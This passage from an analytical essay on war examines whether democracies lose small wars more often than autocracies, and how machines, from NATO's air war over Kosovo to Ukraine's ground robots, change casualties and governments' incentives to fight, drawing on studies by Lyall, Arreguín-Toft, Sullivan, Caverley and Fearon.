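- Autocracies: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 per cent

Democracies would seem to do much worse, by 18 points, although democracy made no difference to any of these wars.

To deal with this, Lyall assembled data on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and used a method called matching. Matching pairs each war that a democracy fought with wars that autocracies fought in similar conditions, for example as an occupier. It drops wars that have no good counterpart, or gives them less weight, and compares the results of the rest. The aim is to approximate an experiment in which the wars differ only in the type of government.

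Lyall found no significant relationship between democracy and defeat, and democracies did not fight significantly shorter wars against insurgents. Duration is a useful second test because a government might leave early under public pressure and still get enough of what it wanted to avoid a defeat. If casualty-averse voters regularly forced early withdrawals, democracies' wars should have been shorter than comparable autocratic wars.

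Many democracies have lost small wars, but so have many autocracies in similar conditions. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether democracies are especially bad at small wars, and it counts heavily against the popular argument that they are.

### What matching cannot rule out

Matching can only balance the conditions that a researcher has measured. Nobody has a good measure of how much a government in 1850 cared about a distant province, or how determined its rebels were. If democracies tended to fight over territory that mattered less to them, or against less determined rebels, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

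Comparing only similar cases can also hide part of democracy's effect if the cases are matched on something that democracy itself causes. Suppose elected governments rely on machines to spare their soldiers, and armies that rely on machines do worse against insurgents. Comparing only equally mechanized armies would then leave out one of the ways democracy leads to defeat.

Governments that provide public services to most of their people tend to face fewer insurgencies, perhaps because fewer people have a reason to rebel. The rebels they face may be unusually committed, so a democracy with an average record against them might be better than average at fighting insurgents. Research that tries to correct for this still finds that political institutions have no effect on who wins.

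Democracies and autocracies may lose small wars at different rates even if a study finds no significant difference. If a study compared 50 wars fought by democracies with 50 similar wars fought by autocracies, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points between their rates of defeat. A true gap of 10 points would be hard to detect, though it would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to fight.

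Some researchers have found that governments lose to insurgents more often when they combine competitive elections with the inclusion of most groups in politics. Neither feature alone affected a government's success. The researchers argue that governments with both are less willing to be ruthless, an explanation close to Merom's. An effect that appears only in combination is easier to find by chance, so it needs more support than one result. But the finding does suggest that "democracy" may be too broad a category to capture the restraint Merom described.

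"Autocracy" is also a broad category. Some autocrats answer to a party or to officers who can remove them, as Portuguese officers did in 1974. If any kind of accountability makes a government more likely to abandon a war, comparing democracies with all autocracies will understate the effect of accountability. Lyall's result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that elections make states lose small wars than against Mack's broader claim that political division does.

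### Opposing strategies

If democracies don't lose unusually often, the question is why strong states of any kind lose. Arreguín-Toft (2001) argues in *How the Weak Win Wars* that it depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. He studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by population and armed forces, and halved the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments.

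He divided strategies into direct ones, which try to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which try to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is what he called barbarism, meaning systematic violations of the laws of war, mostly against civilians.

Arreguín-Toft expected the stronger side to win when both sides use the same approach and to lose when their approaches differ. When both sides fight directly, the stronger army should win quickly because nothing shields the weaker one from it. Guerrillas avoid that army and give up territory to gain time. The stronger side can beat them by attacking civilians, which destroys the support guerrillas depend on. But bombing the civilians of a country that fights with a conventional army tends to harden its resistance.

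The results broadly agree. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the figures from his later book, which extended the period to 2003:

| Strategies | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

In the 2001 article, wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7 when both used the same approach. Their share of these unequal wars rose from about 6 per cent in 1800–1849 to 22 per cent in 1950–1998. Arreguín-Toft argued that this increase helps explain why weaker sides have won more often over time, which Mack's theory cannot explain because the imbalance of power has not changed.

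The weaker side won about 14 of the 22 wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches and about 35 of the 151 in which they used the same approach. The difference in win rates is large, but it leaves most of the stronger side's defeats unexplained, because about seven in ten of them happened in wars that the theory predicted it would win.

Arreguín-Toft's classification of wars may also have favored the theory. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and both are probably more common in guerrilla wars. He classed a bombing campaign as barbarism if the attacker accepted civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast doubt on whether the bombing worked. A failing campaign was therefore more likely to count as barbarism, the strategy that the theory predicts will fail.

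Whether a war counts as a loss also depends on when the researcher judges its outcome. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft (2005) says that the pattern holds for all types of government. It contrasts the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan with an American victory there in 2002 that took a few months, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

Democracy could still matter if voters forbid the methods that defeat guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft himself warned that barbarism risks opposition at home. But elections and a parliament are not enough to prevent it. Britain won the South African War of 1899–1902 after holding Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than all the combatants killed on both sides. The Boer commanders had decided to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. This was long before the wars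 on which Merom based his theory, and British voters today might not tolerate such methods.

Autocracies willing to use harsh methods have not always won quickly. Russia took from 1830 to 1859 to defeat the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus. Arreguín-Toft described how Russian troops cut down the forests of Chechnya to deny the rebels cover and bring up heavy artillery. But he also listed the war among eight in which conciliation, such as amnesties or political reforms, affected the outcome, so harsh methods may not fully explain Russia's victory.

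### Aims that need the enemy's cooperation

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan looked instead at what strong states are trying to achieve. An army can seize territory or overthrow a government by force, but ending popular support for rebels or changing a government's policies depends on the other side choosing to comply. American troops took Baghdad within weeks of the 2003 invasion, but they could not make armed Iraqis accept the new political order.

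According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a Scholars Strategy Network profile that summarizes her research, major powers' interventions with aims achievable by "brute force" lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those with aims that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half succeeded. The powers included the Soviet Union and China as well as the United States, Britain and France, so the pattern does not depend on elections.

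Sullivan's explanation is that strong states find it harder to predict their losses when an aim requires the enemy to comply. A general can roughly estimate the losses involved in capturing a city from the size and equipment of the enemy army. The losses involved in making rebels give up depend on how much the rebels will endure, which they may not know themselves. Strong states therefore enter some wars expecting light losses, suffer heavier ones, and leave when these exceed what the aim is worth to them.

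Choosing wars carefully works when leaders can estimate their chances. An elected leader who is good at predicting battles may be no better than a dictator at predicting how long a foreign population will resist. This helps to reconcile democracies' good record in interstate wars with their famous defeats in small ones.

According to the University of Georgia, where Sullivan then worked, her model gave the right result in 80 per cent of 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War. It put the Soviet Union's chance of success in Afghanistan at 7 per cent and that of the United States in the Gulf War of 1991 at 93 per cent. The 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who always predicted success for the major power would have been right more than half the time. States can also change their aims during a war, and a researcher who knows how the war ended may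 be influenced by that when deciding what a state's main aim was.

Casualties still matter in Sullivan's theory, because they are among the losses that can make a strong state withdraw. But the size of those losses depends largely on the state's aim, and an autocracy can also decide that its losses have become too great.

### When and how a state leaves

Domestic pressure does seem to affect how long democracies keep fighting, but it does not always shorten the war. The Scholars Strategy Network profile describes a 2010 study by Sullivan and a co-author on interventions by powerful democracies. As public approval of the chief executive fell, left-leaning governments became more likely to bring the troops home, while right-leaning governments were inclined to fight on. If unpopularity shortens some wars and lengthens others, the effects could partly cancel out in an average across all democracies,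 which is one possible reason why Lyall found no difference in duration.

Public reluctance to withdraw can also prolong a war. In another study, Sullivan found that the public could be more concerned about the harm from leaving than the harm from fighting. Before a war, people were more willing to support an operation without ground troops. Once an operation had begun, they were more likely to want to continue if their country had sent more than 10,000 ground troops. A large deployment puts more soldiers at risk, but it may also make withdrawal look like a greater defeat.

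Public opposition caused a defeat only if the state would have won by staying in the war. That is plausible when an army is close to an aim it can achieve by force. It is much less plausible for a war like the Soviet one in Afghanistan, if Sullivan's 7 per cent is roughly right. Soviet leaders faced no competitive elections and kept their army there for about nine years, but they still failed. An elected government that left the same war after three years because voters were angry about the deaths would probably have lost too, but with fewer people killed.

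Algeria is a harder case, because the French army was winning militarily when France left. France might have held the country for several more years if domestic politics had allowed it. But to keep Algeria in the long run, France needed millions of Algerians to accept its rule, and the army's success against the FLN's fighters had not achieved that.

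## How governments replace soldiers with money and machines

Between the end of 1955 and 1957, France increased its troops in Algeria two and a half times and its spending on the war almost eightfold. It therefore spent about three times as much per soldier as before, while keeping most conscripts out of the worst fighting. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), argues that France did this deliberately.

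Other governments had tried to save soldiers long before. Britain used aircraft to crush a rebellion in Somaliland in 1920, and Washington Monthly (2026) traces the first crude ground robots to Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States nearly a century ago. Generals want such weapons, but Caverley claims that ordinary voters want them too, and that having them makes voters more willing to go to war.

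### Caverley's median voter

Caverley's model centers on the median voter, who has as many people above them in income as below. A politician who wants a majority has to win this person over. War can raise the median voter's taxes and kill people close to them. Using machines in place of soldiers reduces the danger, and inequality reduces the median voter's tax bill, because when a few people earn much of a country's income they also pay much of its tax.

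In an invented example, a country has five citizens who all pay the same percentage of their income in tax. Winning a war is worth $1,000 to each of them. The government can spend $2,000 to fight it with soldiers, which puts every citizen at risk of being called up. Each would pay $1,200 to avoid that risk. Or the government can spend $8,000 on machines and call up nobody.

| Income | Share of taxes | Cost of the war with soldiers | Cost of the war with machines |
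|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5% | $1,300 | $400 |
| $30,000 | 7.5% | $1,350 | $600 |
| $40,000 (median) | 10% | $1,400 | $800 |
| $60,000 | 15% | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| $250,000 | 62.5% | $2,450 | $5,000 |
| Whole country | 100% | $8,000 | $8,000 |

All five voters oppose the war with soldiers, since it would cost each of them more than the $1,000 they would gain. Three of the five support the war with machines, because the other two would pay most of the cost. Either way, the war costs the country $8,000 and brings it only $5,000 in benefits, so the majority has voted for a war that leaves the country worse off. If all five had equal incomes, each would pay $1,600 for the machines and nobody would want the war.

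The majority would also accept machines that did the job badly. Even if the machines were so unsuited to the war that its expected value fell to $900 per citizen, three citizens would still vote for it. Caverley uses this reasoning to explain why democracies keep using firepower against insurgents when many experts recommend large numbers of troops. He argues that American leaders knew the faults of a firepower-heavy strategy in Vietnam but chose it because they thought the public preferred it.

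Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when others bear the consequences. In a later chapter of *Democratic Militarism*, Caverley compares the median voter to Kant's despot, who could start wars lightly because he gave up nothing for them. He told Holland in *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?* (2014) that war had become "an exercise in check-writing rather than social mobilization".

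### Do voters think this way?

Caverley found that across 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to want higher military spending. In the United States and Israel, they were also more willing to use force. Both results fit the model, but income correlates with education, religion and ties to the armed forces, any of which could affect views of the military. He also found that democracies with many machines per soldier were more likely to try to change the international order by force. But the causation could run the other way, because a government that expects to use force has reason to buy the equipment first.

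Polls from the Vietnam War suggest that even large wars touch few households. In 1967, only 44 per cent of Americans said the war had affected their personal lives, and those people mentioned inflation more often than casualties. But when the same pollsters asked what troubled people about the war, 31 per cent named casualties or killing and only 7 per cent named its rising cost. Many Americans were evidently upset by the deaths of strangers, which would not trouble a voter who cared only about their own family and taxes. If people dislike any of their country's soldiers dying, machines could make war more acceptable to rich and poor alike, and inequality would matter less than Caverley thinks.

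Several scholars raised other problems with the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016), a published exchange about it. David Lake pointed out that the same median-voter model poorly predicts how much democracies redistribute in other policy areas. Payroll and consumption taxes fall on people with ordinary incomes, and the rich have influence beyond their votes. Elizabeth Saunders noted that President Kennedy preferred counterinsurgency to heavy firepower in Vietnam, which fits poorly with the idea that presidents were simply giving voters what they wanted.

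Caverley distinguishes a strong version of the theory, in which well-protected voters push their leaders towards war, from a weak one, in which they stop paying attention and let leaders do as they like. Saunders argued that the two differ more than he allows. If voters push for war, reducing the burden of war on them leads to more war, but if they only stop objecting, the result depends on the leader, and a cautious president could stay as cautious as before. Caverley favours the strong version, but he accepts that voters rarely initiate wars. The weak version seems much more likely to be right, given how little most people follow foreign policy.

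The weak version also doesn't depend on who pays the taxes. The United States borrowed heavily to pay for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan instead of raising taxes, so even rich Americans felt little of the cost at the time.

### Luttwak and post-heroic warfare

Edward Luttwak, the strategist who blamed small families for the public's intolerance of losses, worried that rich countries used force too rarely. In *Toward Post-Heroic Warfare* (1995), he argued that they still planned for the quick, decisive and bloody victories of earlier centuries. Because their publics would no longer accept the losses, he wrote, they often did nothing, even when a modest use of force would have helped.

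Luttwak's solution was for modern states to lower their ambitions. Eighteenth-century rulers, whose professional soldiers were expensive to replace, had often fought slowly and settled for partial gains. He wanted modern states to do the same, using blockades and patient, precise bombing.

Luttwak and Caverley agree that governments will use force more readily when fewer of their soldiers die. They disagree about whether this is good, which depends on what additional wars governments would fight. Stopping a massacre that nobody would otherwise have stopped is a gain. Caverley had in mind expensive victories in wars over trivial stakes, like Britain's in Somaliland, which left Britain with a protectorate that drained the Colonial Office's budget.

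### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air war over Kosovo came close to what Luttwak had recommended. On 24 March 1999 the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its president, Slobodan Milošević, from attacking Kosovo's ethnic Albanian majority. President Bill Clinton said that evening that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. The bombing lasted 78 days, until Milošević agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo.

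No allied soldier or pilot died in combat, though two American soldiers died when their helicopter crashed during training in Albania. Yugoslav air defences shot down two American aircraft, but rescuers recovered both pilots.

For much of the campaign, NATO's pilots stayed above about 15,000 feet, where shoulder-fired missiles and most anti-aircraft guns could not reach them. Tractors and army trucks are hard to tell apart from that height. On 14 April, American pilots bombed what they believed was a column of military vehicles near the town of Djakovica and killed about 70 Albanian refugees. NATO afterwards allowed some pilots to fly lower to check their targets.

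Human Rights Watch later estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians in 90 incidents. Yugoslav officials gave figures from 1,200 to 5,000. Amnesty International argued that the height rule made it very difficult for pilots to distinguish civilians from soldiers. NATO's defenders replied that a guided bomb is about as accurate from 15,000 feet as from 5,000, and that pilots also make mistakes when they are dodging missiles. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences, and recommended against an investigation.

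Flying high probably mattered a lot for moving targets and much less for fixed ones. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, for example, planners had picked the wrong building, and a low-flying pilot would have hit it too. So only some of the 500 deaths resulted from keeping pilots safe.

The decision to rule out ground troops may have mattered more. During the bombing, Yugoslav forces drove about 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo and killed thousands, and aircraft could do little to stop them. But an invasion would have taken months to prepare, so it could not have prevented the first wave of expulsions. It would also have killed people.

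It is also unclear how much of the result the bombing explains. Russia had stopped backing Milošević's position by June, and NATO was talking more seriously about an invasion. Luttwak's methods worked in Kosovo, but perhaps partly because Milošević feared that NATO would abandon them and invade.

### Risk transfer

In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), the sociologist Martin Shaw used wars like Kosovo to develop the idea of risk transfer, which means fighting in ways that move danger from one's own soldiers to civilians, allies or contractors. Shaw argued that Western governments treat deaths among their own troops as a political danger and arrange their wars to avoid them. They do try to spare civilians, but they put their own soldiers first. Commanders do not intend to bomb refugees, but Shaw thought they should expect such mistakes if they choose a way of fighting that produces them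 every few weeks.

Whether a government has transferred a risk depends on what would have happened if its soldiers had accepted more danger. A pilot at 5,000 feet might well have recognized the refugees near Djakovica, so their deaths are a good example of transferred risk, but the embassy bombing is not. The answer also depends on which alternative we consider, because NATO's air war may have been more dangerous for civilians than a lower-flying one but less dangerous than a ground war fought through their towns.

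Governments also pay people outside their armed forces to do dangerous work. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that about 8,000 contractors died in America's wars after 2001, compared with about 7,000 members of its armed forces. Many of the contractors came from poorer countries, and their deaths got little attention in the United States. Even rulers who don't fear elections may prefer losing mercenaries and prisoners to losing regular soldiers. Russia, where voters have far less power, used the Wagner mercenary company at Bakhmut in Ukraine. Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, said he had lost about 20,000 men there, roughly half of them recruited from prisons.

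Local allies often suffer the heaviest losses. The Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia, said that 11,000 of its fighters had died fighting Islamic State by 2019, whereas the United States lost a handful of troops in combat in Syria. Caverley calculated that in 2015 the United States and its allies fired about 6.5 weapons from the air for every soldier they had in Iraq and Syria, compared with 0.1 in Afghanistan. That ratio reflects the use of Iraqi and Kurdish fighters, as well as machines, in place of American soldiers.

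France relied on Algerian recruits in the same way. Caverley writes that they made up 90 per cent of the units pacifying the countryside. This is hard to reconcile with Merom's totals, in which French troops outnumbered Algerian ones by more than four to one, with most of the French in fixed posts. The recruits certainly accepted danger by serving France. After it left in 1962, other Algerians killed many of them in reprisals, with common estimates in the tens of thousands.

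### Do machines make armies worse at fighting insurgents?

States won most of their wars against insurgents in the nineteenth century and far fewer in the twentieth. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) blamed the decline mainly on the vehicles that armies adopted after the First World War. Using data on 286 insurgencies since 1800, they found that more mechanized armies were less likely to win.

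Their explanation is that a mechanized army learns less about the local population. An army that moves on foot and gets its food and other supplies locally has to deal with residents, and it learns from them who the insurgents are. A mechanized army brings its fuel and spare parts from far away, lives on large bases and sees villages from its vehicles. Because it knows less, it either lets insurgents go or attacks people more or less indiscriminately, which turns the population against it.

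Comparing two centuries is difficult because much else changed as well. Colonized peoples became more nationalist, rebels got better weapons and foreign sponsors, and some of the cruelest ways of suppressing them became harder to get away with. Lyall and Wilson tried to account for several of these changes and also compared two American divisions in Iraq, one heavily mechanized and one much less so. But the divisions may also have differed in their commanders and the places they patrolled.

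Van Wie, in *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, describes later work with Jacob Walden that suggests a different conclusion. They tracked American and British battalions in Iraq by district and month from 2004 to 2008 and found that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. Van Wie argues that a crew protected by armour has time to check a target and an accurate gun to hit it with, while a soldier in the open has to shoot back at once or call in artillery.

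Van Wie also argues that how an army uses its vehicles matters more than how many it has. An American tank brigade arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents held most of the city. It cleared them out with its armour, then put soldiers on foot and set up 12 small outposts among the residents. Violence fell steadily over nine months. The brigade's approach probably helped, but local tribes were turning against al-Qaeda during the same months, so it is hard to say how much.

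Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, studied conflicts around the world between 1989 and 2016, measuring mechanization by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. More mechanized governments deliberately killed neither more nor fewer civilians, but the rebels facing them killed more. Mehrl suggests that vehicles make an army better at fighting but worse at gathering information, and that these effects roughly cancel out in how it treats civilians. Rebels under pressure, in this account, turn to coercing civilians because they can no longer persuade or pay them.

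A robot's operator is in less danger than any tank crew and so has even less need to shoot first, which could spare civilians if Van Wie is right. But a robot is even less able than a tank crew to build relationships with villagers. Drones can watch a road for days, which gives an army information that the divisions Lyall and Wilson studied lacked, but a camera cannot easily show whom a family supports or why. Unmanned forces should therefore help most when the enemy is easy to recognize from a distance.

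### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Ukraine has gone further than any other country in using ground robots. Its forces completed 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, about one every 85 seconds (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). In January they had completed 7,511. Units earn points for each mission they log, which they can exchange for equipment. This encourages them to record every trip, and perhaps to make two trips when one would be enough, so the amount of work may have grown somewhat less than the number of missions.

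Ukraine's ground robots mostly do haulage. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) reports that about 95 per cent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the leading brigades, involve supplies or evacuation and only 2 per cent involve combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons in a single month a year later. The brigade says that robots now evacuate all its wounded and dead from the battlefield. Heavy aerial drones bring some of the most exposed positions almost all their food, water and ammunition.

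Robots let commanders keep attempting a rescue after losses they would not accept among stretcher-bearers. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades sent six robots to fetch him, and the Russians destroyed all six. The seventh brought him back after a trip of 64 kilometres.

Robots do fight, though rarely:

- In late 2025 a remote-controlled machine gun on tracks or wheels reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldier beside it, as described in Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. It needed maintenance and more ammunition every 48 hours.
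- In July 2026 an unmanned boat landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it opened fire. Two years earlier Ukraine had raided the same place with commandos.
- In the autumn of 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers. Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

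The robot held a position for 45 days, but it only had to stop people from approaching. It would be far less useful for searching houses or guarding prisoners.

### Who drives them

People steer nearly all of these machines. Bidochko cites an estimate from the head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, that no more than 1 per cent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Each extra drone generally needs another operator. Routes through the danger zone are often 15 to 20 kilometres long and the robots travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, so an operator may have to control one for hours by radio, satellite or fibre-optic link. If the link fails, the robot can get stuck in a crater.

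The use of ground robots is changing quickly. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, along a route soldiers had scanned beforehand, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. A few days later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported a longer operation by robots with software from the manufacturer Tencore. The company called it the first of its kind in the world.

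Autonomous weapons choose what to attack, unlike a robot that drives itself along a supply route, and some have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a flying bomb, can circle over an area, find an enemy radar that its operators had not located, and dive into it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 count by Bode and Watts that found at least 24 models of these weapons, called loitering munitions, in 16 countries. Some makers advertise the ability to find and follow individual people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such capabilities in combat without human control, so the 1 per cent estimate may not cover everything.

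Robots also need many people to support them. More than 200 Ukrainian companies build them, soldiers and civilians train at specialized schools, and repair teams work close to the front. One brigade told Tencore that it was losing two to five ground robots a day, so people must deliver and prepare up to 150 replacements a month. These jobs are safer than carrying a stretcher across open ground but still dangerous. Even bases far behind the fighting came under attack in the 2026 war with Iran.

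### Programmes in other countries

Russia is the only other country using ground robots in a comparable war. Observers have documented at least 32 Russian models and confirmed 20 of them in combat, according to Bidochko, but Russia runs far fewer ground robot missions than Ukraine does. The size of its fleet is uncertain. Ukrainian officials say they hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone, but the Ukrainian General Staff's count since 2022 was only 3,213 in late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Some robots in the larger figure may have survived being hit.

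The United States has long flown large remotely piloted aircraft but has struggled to field ground robots. The Army's Future Combat Systems and Robotic Combat Vehicle programmes stalled over cost or survivability. In 2026 the Army started another programme, Mission Autonomy, to combine existing machines for engineering, firepower and supply. In the air, the Pentagon planned in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme; press reports at the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. The Valkyrie, an unmanned jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, costs far less than they do, at $2 million to $5 million.

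China wants its Wing Loong drones to depend less on remote operators, and both China and Russia have said that large-scale automation of their forces should begin between 2028 and 2030. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed unmanned combat aircraft, large robot submarines and four-legged ground robots. The parade is poor evidence of how these weapons would perform in a war, and China has not fought one since they appeared.

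These governments have different motives. In Bennett's *Changing the Calculus of War* (2024), casualty aversion among political and military leaders seemed to explain why Britain and Israel adopted remote and autonomous weapons, but Australia's leaders cared more about gaining a strategic advantage. Ukraine is fighting for survival and is short of soldiers, so it would want robots however many deaths its voters were willing to accept. The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026) describes manpower as one of Ukraine's greatest constraints.

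### Have fewer soldiers died?

Robots have almost certainly saved some Ukrainian soldiers, including the man who waited 33 days, but it is much harder to say how many. The most quoted figure comes from the Ukrainian General Staff, which estimated in 2024 that systematic use of ground robots could reduce losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. That is a best case, and a model produced it before most of the robots existed. A proper test would need casualty figures for individual units, which Ukraine does not publish.

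Even with those figures, comparing losses with and without robots would be difficult. Suppose a brigade loses 100 men holding a position supplied by robots. Without robots, it might have lost 150, or it might have run out of water, retreated in the first week and lost 40. Robots can save the people who would have carried the supplies, but they can also keep the infantry in danger for longer by making it possible to supply the position.

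Unmanned weapons also made the job this dangerous. Russian drones made the roads near the front impassable for ordinary vehicles, so some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their posts. Ukraine's use of ground robots is largely a response to this danger. When both sides have drones, each side's machines protect its own soldiers but kill the other's, so total losses can stay high.

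A strong state fighting a weak opponent might do much better, because the opponent would have fewer drones. But such a state could already bomb with very little risk in 1999. Most of the soldiers it lost in later wars died on the ground, while patrolling or driving supplies between bases. Robots could take over some of the driving, but Bidochko warns that an army fighting far from home would have to bring its spare parts, repair teams and communications, whereas Ukraine's workshops are a few hours' drive from the front.

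## How safer soldiers change a government's reasons to fight

A government has less to lose by going to war when its soldiers are safer, and its threats are also easier to believe. An opponent who believes a threat may give way without a fight. Anyone making the common claim that safer soldiers lead to more war therefore has to explain why the two sides fail to settle first.

### War as a failed bargain

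Political scientist Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight at all. War wastes lives and money, so both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever settlement eventually ended it. Fearon treated war as a gamble in which both sides bear these losses whoever wins.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a piece of territory worth 1 to each of them. They can divide it, or they can fight and let the winner take everything. A would win with a probability of 0.7, and fighting would cost B 0.2. B can expect 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from a war, so it would rather give up anything less than 0.9 of the territory than fight. A can expect 0.7 minus its own costs, and the least it will accept depends on how high those are:

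| | A risks many soldiers | A risks few soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| A's cost of war | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Least A will accept | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Most B will give | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As long as each side knows the other's costs, a deal exists in both cases, but A gets more when its soldiers are safe. If B makes the lowest offer A will accept, A's share rises from 0.40 to 0.68 without any fighting. Even if war cost A nothing, any split that gave A between 0.70 and 0.90 would be better for both sides than war, because B would still want to avoid its own losses. The range of possible deals closes only if war costs neither side anything, and Fearon showed that even then two cautious governments would rather settle than fight.

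Costs in this model are relative to what is at stake, so the same losses count for more when the issue is minor. If A cares so little about an issue that sending soldiers would cost it 0.80, a war of choice over that issue is worth −0.10 to A, and B can ignore its threats. If machines cut the cost to 0.05, the war is worth 0.65 to A, and B has to hand over that much or fight. A could then coerce B over issues that it would once have left alone.

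Fearon treated each state as one person. His model left out the fact that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he thought this very important. For an accountable government, A's cost is best read as the political cost to its leaders. Deaths among their own soldiers add to that cost, while foreign deaths may add much less.

### When one side misjudges the other

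Now suppose B does not know whether A's cost is 0.30 or 0.02. B may be able to count A's machines, but it cannot see how many soldiers A would still have to risk or how much A's voters would mind losing them. B can make one offer, and A will fight if the offer is too low.

1. If B offers 0.68, A accepts whatever its costs are, and B keeps 0.32.
2. If B offers 0.40, A accepts if its cost is high, and B keeps 0.60. If A's cost is low, it fights, and B can expect only 0.10.
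3. Let q be the probability, in B's view, that A's cost is high. The low offer is then worth 0.60q + 0.10(1 − q), or 0.10 + 0.50q.
4. The low offer is better for B if 0.10 + 0.50q is more than 0.32, which means that q is more than 0.44.

B therefore makes the low offer when it thinks A is more than 44 per cent likely to be the high-cost type, and war follows if A is the low-cost type. If B has judged the odds correctly, the chance of war is 20 per cent when q is 0.80 and 55 per cent when q is 0.45. When q is 0.43, B makes the higher offer and there is no war. In this example the danger is greatest when B is unsure whether A's soldiers are safe, and it disappears once B is fairly confident that they are. So the years in which armies are adopting machines could be more dangerous than the years after.

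A cannot solve the problem by telling B its true cost, because B has no reason to believe it. If A's cost were high, A would gain 0.28 by claiming it was low. Fearon argued that only costly signals, such as mobilizing troops or making a public promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking, are convincing. Some of these signals make war more likely.

In Fearon's own version of the model, A makes the demand without knowing B's costs. Lower costs for A can then cause a war even if B knows everything about A. Suppose B's cost is either 0.20 or, if B is more determined, 0.05. A can safely demand 0.75, which B will accept in either case, or it can demand 0.90, which a determined B will refuse. If A risks many soldiers, the higher demand is worth making only when A thinks B is at least 70 per cent likely to give in. If A risks few soldiers, 32 per cent is enough. At even odds, A would make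 the safe demand if it had to send soldiers and the higher one if it could send machines, and the higher demand would lead to war half the time. Fearon proved more generally that, under fairly broad conditions, there is always some risk of war if the state making the demand has low enough costs.

More coercion is therefore a safer prediction than more war. A gets better terms in every version of the example, but the two sides fight only if one is unsure about the other.

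States can also fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. A declining state may attack a rising one now rather than accept the terms it expects to face later. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to fail in this way. If one country were automating its army much faster than a rival, the rival might have reason to attack before the machines were ready.

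### The moral hazard argument

In Caverley's voter model, moral hazard comes from voters who get a war mostly at other people's expense. Critics of drones worry, more simply, that leaders will use force more carelessly when nobody on their own side can get hurt.

John Kaag and Sarah Kreps raised this worry in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, a New York Times essay from July 2012. They retold Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who used a ring of invisibility to seduce a queen and seize a throne. His acts were still wrong even though the ring let him commit them safely. Kaag and Kreps argued that a government that can kill people without losing troops likewise still has to ask whether it should. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy in Focus, they added that accurate weapons can make officials lax about whom to target, because a missile can be precise even when a term like "enemy combatant" is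 vague.

In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) applied the argument to democracies in particular. Drones appeal to elected leaders because they seem to save money, spare soldiers and hit targets precisely enough to satisfy the laws of war. Of the 34 countries that had medium or large drones in 2011, 24 were democracies. This supports the argument only modestly, since more than half of all countries were democracies by then, and richer countries can more easily afford drones.

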